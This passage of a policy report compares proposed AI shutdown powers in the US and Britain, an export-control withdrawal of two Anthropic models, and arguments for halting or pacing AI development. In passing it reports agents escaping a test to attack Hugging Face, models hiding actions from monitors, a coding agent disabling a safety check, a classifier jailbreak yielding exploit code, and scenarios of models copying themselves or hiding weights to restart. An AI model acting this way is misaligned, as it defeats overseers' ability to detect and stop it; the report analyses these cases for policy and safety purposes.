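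Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also leaves a dangerous model in storage, where someone might steal it.

The company has until nine on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it uses the full 48 hours, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout, so a mistaken order could keep a model offline for a week before the department had to reply. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

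DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The Act tries to secure that cooperation with fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general duties and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The developer in the earlier example, which would lose $5 million by going offline for a weekend, could owe $40 million for refusing. But if a model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, its developer would lose more revenue from a day offline than it would owe under the highest fine, leaving aside savings on computing. For the largest companies, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the order is probably a stronger threat than the fines.

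An exception for technical defects weakens the duty to keep a working switch. A company does not violate the Act if its switch fails because of a defect that it corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose engineers broke the switch in March by moving a model to new servers, and nobody tried it until a shutdown order arrived in June. If they repaired it within three weeks, the company might owe no penalty, even though the model had kept running in the meantime. Regular drills would have revealed the defect in time, but the Act does not require them. The Secretary could perhaps add them to the rule, or recommend them in the voluntary shutdown standards that the department must publish within 180 days.

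### What the Act would miss

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the part about measures that companies might have to prepare. The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A finding that a released model could design a dangerous pathogen would not be enough on its own if nobody had yet used the model to do so.

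This also weakens one of the sponsors' examples. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem of the two Anthropic models, which it describes as having very advanced hacking abilities. But having those abilities does not count as an incident, so officials might have to use export law again for a similar model.

In other respects the requirement is easy to meet. A model causes a covered incident if it hides a single action from its monitor, and a coding agent arguably causes one if it switches off a safety check without permission. These are sensible warning signs, and waiting for ten deaths would be worse. But the Act sets no minimum severity for them, so the Secretary would have wide discretion over which to act on.

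Stopping several companies at once would also be difficult, because an order requires an incident and goes to "the covered entity at issue". If one developer's model began taking over other people's computers, and four rivals' models had the same weakness, the Secretary could apparently order only the first developer to act. The government power was supposed to avoid relying on voluntary shutdowns, but the rivals would still have to stop voluntarily. ControlAI nevertheless supports the bill as a first step.

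The Act's treatment of testing matters even more, because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The Act covers only incidents that take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The government could argue that this exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped their test environment, because the Act defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the Act has no such definition for "other structured testing", and that the agents were still working on their evaluation when they attacked.

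OpenAI might also argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act because it has no outside users and has earned nothing. The strength of that argument depends on whether the revenue test applies to each model or to everything the company sells. Some exclusion for testing is necessary because researchers provoke concealment and sabotage on purpose, and might otherwise have to report each successful experiment. Lawmakers could solve most of the problem by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

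The Act mostly does not allow the government to stop downloaded copies of open-weight models, because their developer cannot shut them down. An order could apply to a large cloud company that ran a copy for customers, because the Act covers companies that operate a system as well as those that built it. But the cloud company would have to earn $500 million from that technology, so smaller hosts and private users could keep running their copies.

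It is also unclear whether a covered company could release a model's weights at all. Nobody can maintain the ability to "shut down" a system once the public has copies, so the duty, read literally, might ban the open release of large models. If the duty covers only the company's own service, it has no effect on the copies. The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the Act's definitions, but the Act does not specify which reading applies.

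The Act does not require the Secretary to consider emergency retraining. It does require the Secretary to consider using an earlier version of the model, but that does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. Retraining could be one way of "disabling or restricting a capability", although a simple filter would also fit that description. The Act also contains no test that a model must pass before its developer turns it back on, and no rule about when an order expires.

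### The British amendment

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a different kind of power, which would let a minister close the data centres that run AI. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the proposal, which would have amended a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Sobel told MPs in June that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

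The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It differs from the American bill in several ways:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can stop | A covered company's AI system | A data centre, or an AI system that it runs |
| Finding needed | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
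| Drills | Not required | Regular emergency exercises |
| Before restarting | No conditions | An incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed if possible by a debate in each House |
| Court challenge | Federal appeals court | High Court, which can order compensation |

The amendment is stronger on preparation. Data centres used for AI would need shutdown equipment and a secure channel for receiving shutdown orders. Staff would have to practise receiving and obeying these orders, and failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. Officials could also close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, so they would depend less on the company's cooperation.

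A power over data centres also covers some open-weight models. If a British data centre were running a dangerous one, the minister could order the centre to stop, regardless of who built the model or how much it earned. But copies abroad or on private computers would keep running, and closing a whole data centre would cut off customers whose work had nothing to do with AI.

The minister could act before a catastrophe if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system had already failed and that the failure carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption or loss of life. This test requires less proof than the American bill but a more severe threat, since a model that merely hid something from its monitor would not qualify.

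Sobel said that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, but the amendment does not clearly achieve this. The AI system behind the emergency must be "used or deployed" by a data centre, and the amendment defines that phrase as being available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model still in training or internal testing would normally be available to neither group. The same is true of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the British text has much the same gap as the American one.

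Passing the amendment would only have allowed ministers to create the power later, by making regulations. The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June, but Sobel's amendment was not among the three that went to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*.

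In October the government proposed its own clause. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused. These powers might help officials learn of a danger sooner, but officials would still need another way to stop the model.

### ControlAI's wider plan

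ControlAI worked with Sobel on the amendment, as it explains in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In its own proposal, ControlAI goes further and calls for companies and governments to have kill switches, perhaps along with an international one. It describes these switches more as "safety procedures and protocols" than as a physical button.

To make sure that the switches work, ControlAI suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punishing companies that do not take part. It bases this drill on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. If everything restarted properly, the direct cost of ten minutes' downtime a year would be small, about $190,000 for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The drill would show whether the switches worked and whether the services came back. If companies knew the date in advance,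 though, it would not test whether anyone could recognise an emergency or would be willing to act on it, the two steps that took Alder 48 of its 50 hours.

Under the international switch, a leader with evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power was catastrophically dangerous would warn other leaders, and each would shut down any system trained with a similar amount. Governments could then stop all five developers in the earlier example after an incident at only one. But they would also shut down models without the fault, because models trained with the same amount of computing power can behave very differently. Every government would also have to believe the warning, even if it came from a rival whose own companies were behind in the race. The hotline is only a partial precedent, because it carries messages but leaves each side free to decide how to respond.

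## The case against a government shutdown power

Opponents of a shutdown power fear that attackers could turn it against the public and that officials will use it to punish companies they dislike. They also object that nobody has settled who may use it or when. All three concerns can be tested against a US government order from June 2026. On 12 June, about six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the government took two of Anthropic's models offline by sending the company a letter. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

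### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems) to block requests that looked like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

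The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and later reported that at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it.

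In a letter that arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it did so before midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

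Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the legal basis. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under its rules, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only by "releasing" it, and a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by training their own on large numbers of such answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he too doubted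 that remote use was an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members also doubted that existing law covered it.

American customers lost access along with foreign ones. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing an established model would probably do more harm.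 Customers also had little hope of compensation. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* quotes Anthropic's standard terms, under which the company may suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for the customer's losses.

Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.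 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

The case shows that the US government can get a hosted model withdrawn worldwide within hours, even without a kill-switch law. Nobody can tell from it whether the withdrawal prevented an attack. It is also poor evidence about whether an out-of-control model could be stopped, because Fable did not resist and Anthropic's staff complied at once.

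### A switch that attackers could use

A July article in the Washington Examiner by lawyers and technologists opens with an AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed its servers' passwords to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article treats such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for law. It argues that a compulsory kill switch would not solve the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure.

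CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* describes a compulsory switch as a deliberately built weakness that criminals and hostile states will try to exploit. Banks, power grids and water systems are starting to use AI agents. An attacker who wanted to disable many of them might need only a password stolen from the developer, rather than having to break into each one.

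Someone might also get a model shut down by forging an order. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving an unexplained letter on a Friday evening, and a forger would benefit from the same quick compliance. Anthropic presumably had ways to confirm that the letter was genuine, but heavy fines for delay would give a company less time to check. The British amendment's secure channel for shutdown orders would reduce this danger.

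Making a shutdown switch more reliable can also make it easier to abuse. It is sensible for OpenAI's Control Room to block research jobs when it breaks down, but if a hospital's service worked the same way, an attacker could shut the service down by breaking the controller.

The article's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. CyberScoop presents a serious flaw that researchers found a year later as a case of outsiders exploiting the back door. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. That makes it a better precedent for a shutdown switch that fails when officials need it than for one that an outsider triggers. The article also acknowledges that the chip put private messages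 at risk, while a kill switch puts the service at risk.

Supporters can reply that the switch already exists. Any developer that hosts its own model can turn it off, as Anthropic did, and attackers can already try to take control of that switch. The American bill would require companies to maintain their own switches and have officials send orders to company staff. This adds much less risk than giving officials a remote control of their own.

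The risk also depends on how many systems one switch can stop. Suppose a day's outage at one developer would cost its customers $300 million, and a new emergency switch raises the chance of a malicious outage by half a percentage point a year. The expected cost is $1.5 million a year. If the switch also has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of preventing a $1 billion disaster, its expected saving is $5 million a year, and it is worth having. But suppose a single central switch stops five developers at once. Customers could not move to a rival, so the outage might cost $3 billion, and the expected cost would rise to $15 million a year. To break even, the central switch would have to prevent three times as much harm as in the first example.

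The Washington Examiner article calls instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. CyberScoop's article adds clear rules on liability. Some of these measures protect against both rogue agents and malicious shutdowns, as when a water company can run its pumps without AI. But if the measures fail, the system still needs to be stopped. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

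### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) acknowledge that the public is worried, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But they object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

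The June order was unclear in each of these ways. Lutnick signed the letter, but Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that assessing the models was the job of another part of the department. He also said that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress, including Lieu, had asked Lutnick on 18 June "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored". Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked what evidence the department had and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard.

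The letter was also unclear about what would stop. Its wording restricted only foreigners, but it caused a total shutdown. An order that referred to things the company's software can recognise, such as accounts, tools or types of request, would have had a narrower effect. Officials could, for example, have told Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to an older model until the new classifier was ready.

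Judging the evidence was the hardest part, because the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique added almost nothing to existing tools. A scale like this would have given both sides a question they could test in June, though it would not have settled the argument.

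Lawmakers can remove much of this confusion by naming the official, listing the possible orders and stating what the official must find first. The American bill and the British amendment both do this to some extent. But any draft must trade some precision against the ability to act early. Under the American bill, officials must wait for an incident, which makes it fairly clear when they may act, but they may act too late. The British test of "reasonable grounds" leaves more room for dispute about when it is met.

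### Use without a standard

Rozenshtein objects to a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", not to a shutdown power as such. He thinks Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

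There were reasons to suspect a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

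Other facts support the security explanation. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, once a new safeguard was in place. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although this was a request and not an order like the one Anthropic received. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the aim was to attack Anthropic or to be extremely strict about national security. The main harm of an unexplained order is that outsiders cannot tell whether it is honest or vindictive, and the company cannot respond to reasons the government hasn't given.

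A shutdown power also gives officials something to bargain with. When its models returned, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to major new models, computing power for government testing and staff for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much resulted from the order. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government.

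By mid-July the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The framework behind the process was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). If companies obey because they fear an order, officials may never have to issue one, and then courts would have no order to review and Congress would receive no report of one.

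### What better drafting could fix

Supporters of a shutdown law answer these objections with safeguards, most of which the June order lacked.

| Safeguard | What happened in June | What it could have changed | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated orders | One order ended all access | Officials could have restricted hacking requests and left the rest of Fable running | A narrow filter can take days to build |
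| Consultation | No other department had to agree | Another department might have spotted a factual mistake | Every department answers to the same president |
| Notice with reasons | The letter contained no specific reasons | Anthropic could have answered the evidence or fixed the fault first | A fast-moving emergency may leave no time for it |
| Fast review | A customer sued on day 11, and the controls lasted 18 days | A judge could have ended a mistaken order within days | Judges may struggle to assess secret technical evidence |
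| Reports to the legislature | Members of Congress had to write and ask for the facts | Congress would have received them automatically | The report comes after the shutdown |

If the officials were acting in good faith, these safeguards would probably have led to a better outcome in June. The officials would have had to describe the bypass to Anthropic, which could have shown them within days what other models could do. The dispute might then have ended with a new filter and no shutdown. Officials who wanted to punish the company could still have exaggerated secret evidence, but they would have had to put their reasons in writing and defend them to a judge. The review would need to be quicker than the one in the American bill. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) also proposes building free-speech protections into any system for licensing weights, whether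 or not weights count as speech.

Poor drafting is the main cause of confusion about who decides, orders broader than the danger requires, and unexplained decisions. Any government power can be abused, though good drafting makes abuse harder. Attackers are a danger even without a government power, because developers need their own shutdown switches, but the danger grows if officials build a central one.

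Careful drafting of a shutdown law would help people abroad least, because they cannot vote out the officials who cut them off and the law would mainly protect American companies and customers. After the June order, politicians across Europe called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI. If allies moved to their own models or to open-weight ones, each American shutdown order would protect fewer people than the last.

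None of this makes a strong case for having no statute, because the government has already shown that it can act without one. Rejecting the American bill would leave the export letter in place, with no published standard and no duty to explain. But passing the bill would not solve that problem by itself, because an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could send another letter unless Congress also limited the use of export law for this purpose.

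## The case that controls on deployed systems come too late

Even a well-drafted shutdown order works only on a model that someone can still reach, and it cannot undo harm already done. Several researchers and the head of one leading AI company conclude that controls on deployed systems come too late for the worst failures.

By relying on its practised stop, Birch assumes that it will survive the first bad weekend and that the refund agent will still be running somewhere its staff can cut it off. Both assumptions are safe for false refunds, but not for every AI failure. Switching off a model does not stop a contagious virus it has already helped someone make and release, or shut down copies an agent has made of itself on thousands of strangers' computers. Such failures have to be prevented, which is why Marchant and Stevens made an exception for irreversible harm.

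An imperfect emergency stop is also more worrying when a single failure could be irreversible. Suppose a stop works nine times out of ten, and a company needs it ten times over several years. The chance that it fails at least once is about 65 per cent. For Birch, a failure means a weekend of false refunds costing $1 million, and its staff learn from it to repair the stop. After an irreversible failure, there may be nobody in a position to use the lesson.

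*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control of an AI system would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". A response plan helps only in the costly cases, and even those can be hard to bring to an end. A system might hide pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when the authorities are reported to be relaxing their emergency measures, though the model might then run very slowly.

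Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think shutting down a system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research on three last resorts: turning off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons.

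The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of this. But in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that equally misguided but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

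### Building the ability to halt

One conclusion is that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI work before it produces a system like that. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, list 35 measures that would help. They rate 15 as free of technical hurdles, 12 as needing significant effort and eight as lacking even a working prototype. The measures fall into six groups:

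| Group | What it is for | A measure with no technical hurdles | A measure without a working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Finding the hardware | Tracking shipments from manufacturers | Chips that verify their own location |
| Chip manufacturing | Limiting new hardware | Closing chip factories in a way that others can verify | Checking that new chips contain built-in controls |
| Compute monitoring | Controlling what the hardware does | Kill switches in data centres | Monitoring home computers |
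| Other monitoring | Seeing what developers are building | Protected channels for whistleblowers | AI systems that audit developers |
| Limiting spread | Keeping dangerous models and methods from getting out | Restricting open-weight releases | Models that run only on particular hardware |
| Research | Slowing the discovery of more efficient methods | Tracking key researchers | None |

The controls a government needs depend on how early it acts. If nobody has built a dangerous model, limits on training may be enough. Once such a model exists, officials may also have to control inference, and if its weights have spread, they may have to monitor consumers' computers. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan for governments that act only after serious harm. It starts with an emergency shutdown and then puts AI chips worldwide under monitoring. Another of their plans would stop the production of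 new AI chips. Rival states could verify the halt by watching factories from satellites and measuring their electricity use.

Barnett and colleagues concede that a halt would delay some benefits and greatly expand governments' authority over AI. But they argue that many advantages of narrower AI would remain, and that controlling a dangerous system after its release would be more intrusive and might not work at all. Their plans are far from ready, since most depend on at least some measures that have no prototypes.

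### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) shares the worry, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, expects great benefits from it and believes that developers can make it safe. He wants a law to slow progress instead. It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly AI can improve AI, and hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

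The testing rules would let the government block a training run inside a company as well as a release. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, describes the combined effect as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that posed no imminent danger. This power would cover models that have no outside users yet, which the AI Kill Switch Act and the British amendment may miss for that reason. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, which was much of Anthropic's complaint about the June order. In September he had also considered capping the computing power used for research, but he now prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities because they reward companies for making models safer.

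Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that this help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If each model speeds up work on its successor, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has learned to control them. To limit this, Amodei proposes that a company that has trained a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

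Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Parekh notes does not apply to safety and security work. Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The short wait suggests that a company will give up little on its own, which is a reason to require the longer one by law.

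Even the longer wait might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had written in September of using to make AI safer. They are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but any rule that restricts only the newest AI will have this weakness. A wait also does not contain an AI model that escapes during it.

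Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's pacing proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. The main obstacle to stopping is Amodei's fear of losing to authoritarian states, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

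### Preparing society

Halting and slowing both require governments to know who is building dangerous models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect this to become less practical as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules for all models above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover small firms and perhaps individuals.

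Bernardi and colleagues conclude that society also needs to adapt, which means reducing the harm that a given AI ability does once people have it. They describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Identify and compare possible responses.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, then start again.

In one example, terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Planners first work out how the attack would unfold. They then look for ways to avoid it, such as international agreements to prosecute the attackers, and ways to defend against it, such as using AI to find and repair weak points. They also plan how to remedy the damage, for example with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Once these measures are in place, planners can learn from a drill that goes badly what to work on in the next round.

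Adaptation works well against models that nobody controls, because a measure such as a hospital's backup generator works no matter who built the model or how many copies exist. It works less well against irreversible harm, because adapting takes time. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some damage could become permanent if a danger goes unchecked even briefly. They advise developers to release advanced models in stages to give society more time, so they too rely partly on control before wide release.

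### Making containment bearable

Containing a runaway system can be disastrous. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. A leader who expected that result might refuse to give the order, or give it too late to work. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic containment if they know its side effects are bearable, and wants countries to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power in advance.

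Suppose a runaway system would cause $500 billion of damage, and shutting down a country's networks would prevent all of it but cost $200 billion. The shutdown is worth ordering only if officials think the threat is at least 40 per cent likely to be real. If preparation cuts the cost to $40 billion, 8 per cent is enough. The lower threshold matters because officials may be unable to confirm such a threat quickly. But a cheaper shutdown is easier to order by mistake or for political reasons.

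Gruetzemacher also wants engineers to turn impossible cases into costly ones. For instance, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no hacker could bypass. Gruetzemacher thinks these measures are politically easier because they do not require slowing AI development or solving the problem of making AI safe. Even so, no state has acted on research into feeding people after a catastrophe. The framework also does not address how officials would detect a loss of control, and stockpiles will not help if leaders learn of one too late.

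### The reply from the resilience side

Those who favour controls after release answer that limits set in advance rest on uncertain forecasts. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about the forecast behind Amodei's speed limit. Earlier predictions have been wrong in both directions. Marchant and Stevens thought in 2017 that catastrophic AI was a remote concern. Others called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks that made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, OpenAI learned of specific faults to fix from the Hugging Face break-in.

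Limits also do harm even if the danger never arrives. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but Bernardi and colleagues note that it could also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any delay will mean that some patients die before a cure arrives.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He would let development go faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slow it when they are not. Under such a rule, a company that could prove its emergency controls worked could argue for moving faster. However, he says nobody yet knows how to put pacing into practice.

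The reply is convincing when harms are small and people can learn from each one, but much weaker when the first observed harm could be a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides, because it was a warning that did little damage, but the next failure may not be as mild.

### Where the two sides disagree

| Failure | Can someone still stop the system? | Can people repair the harm? | Do the sides disagree? |
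|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays false refunds | Yes | Yes | No, a tested stop is enough |
| A hosted model helps someone make a virus | Yes | Not once the virus has spread | Partly, over whether tests before release are enough or the government should be able to block training |
| Criminals misuse an open-weight model | Not everywhere | It depends on the crime | Yes, over whether to restrict such releases or prepare for them |
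| An agent copies itself to private computers | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes, mostly over how likely it is and how soon |
| Institutions gradually lose the ability to work without AI | Yes, but at great cost | Slowly | Not much, since neither a kill switch nor a 60-day wait would prevent it |

The argument that controls on deployed systems come too late does not apply to most of the failures companies have had so far. It is also not a reason to neglect those controls, because a government that halted AI development would still need to stop any dangerous models already running.

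The sharpest disagreement is over agents that spread beyond anyone's control, and evidence could narrow it. If models still cannot spread this way by September 2027, when the period covered by Amodei's botnet forecast ends, waiting for observed harm will look more reasonable. If testers find the ability earlier in a sealed environment, governments will be able to justify blocking further training without relying on a forecast.

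## Can a deployed model be stopped in time?

To stop a faulty model, people have to notice that something is wrong, verify that it is a real emergency, decide to act, carry out the stop, and confirm that every copy has stopped. The process takes at least as long as its slowest step, so a company gains little by speeding up a step that is already quick. Noticing the problem took Alder 40 of its 50 hours, so an instant switch would have saved it only two hours.

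Staff can also stop the model as soon as an alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, though they will sometimes stop a model that is working properly. Customers lose some service while staff verify the alarm and decide what to do, but the delay does no further harm. Most of the harm usually ends when most of the copies stop, but confirming that every copy has stopped still matters because a missed one can keep running until somebody finds it.

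### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

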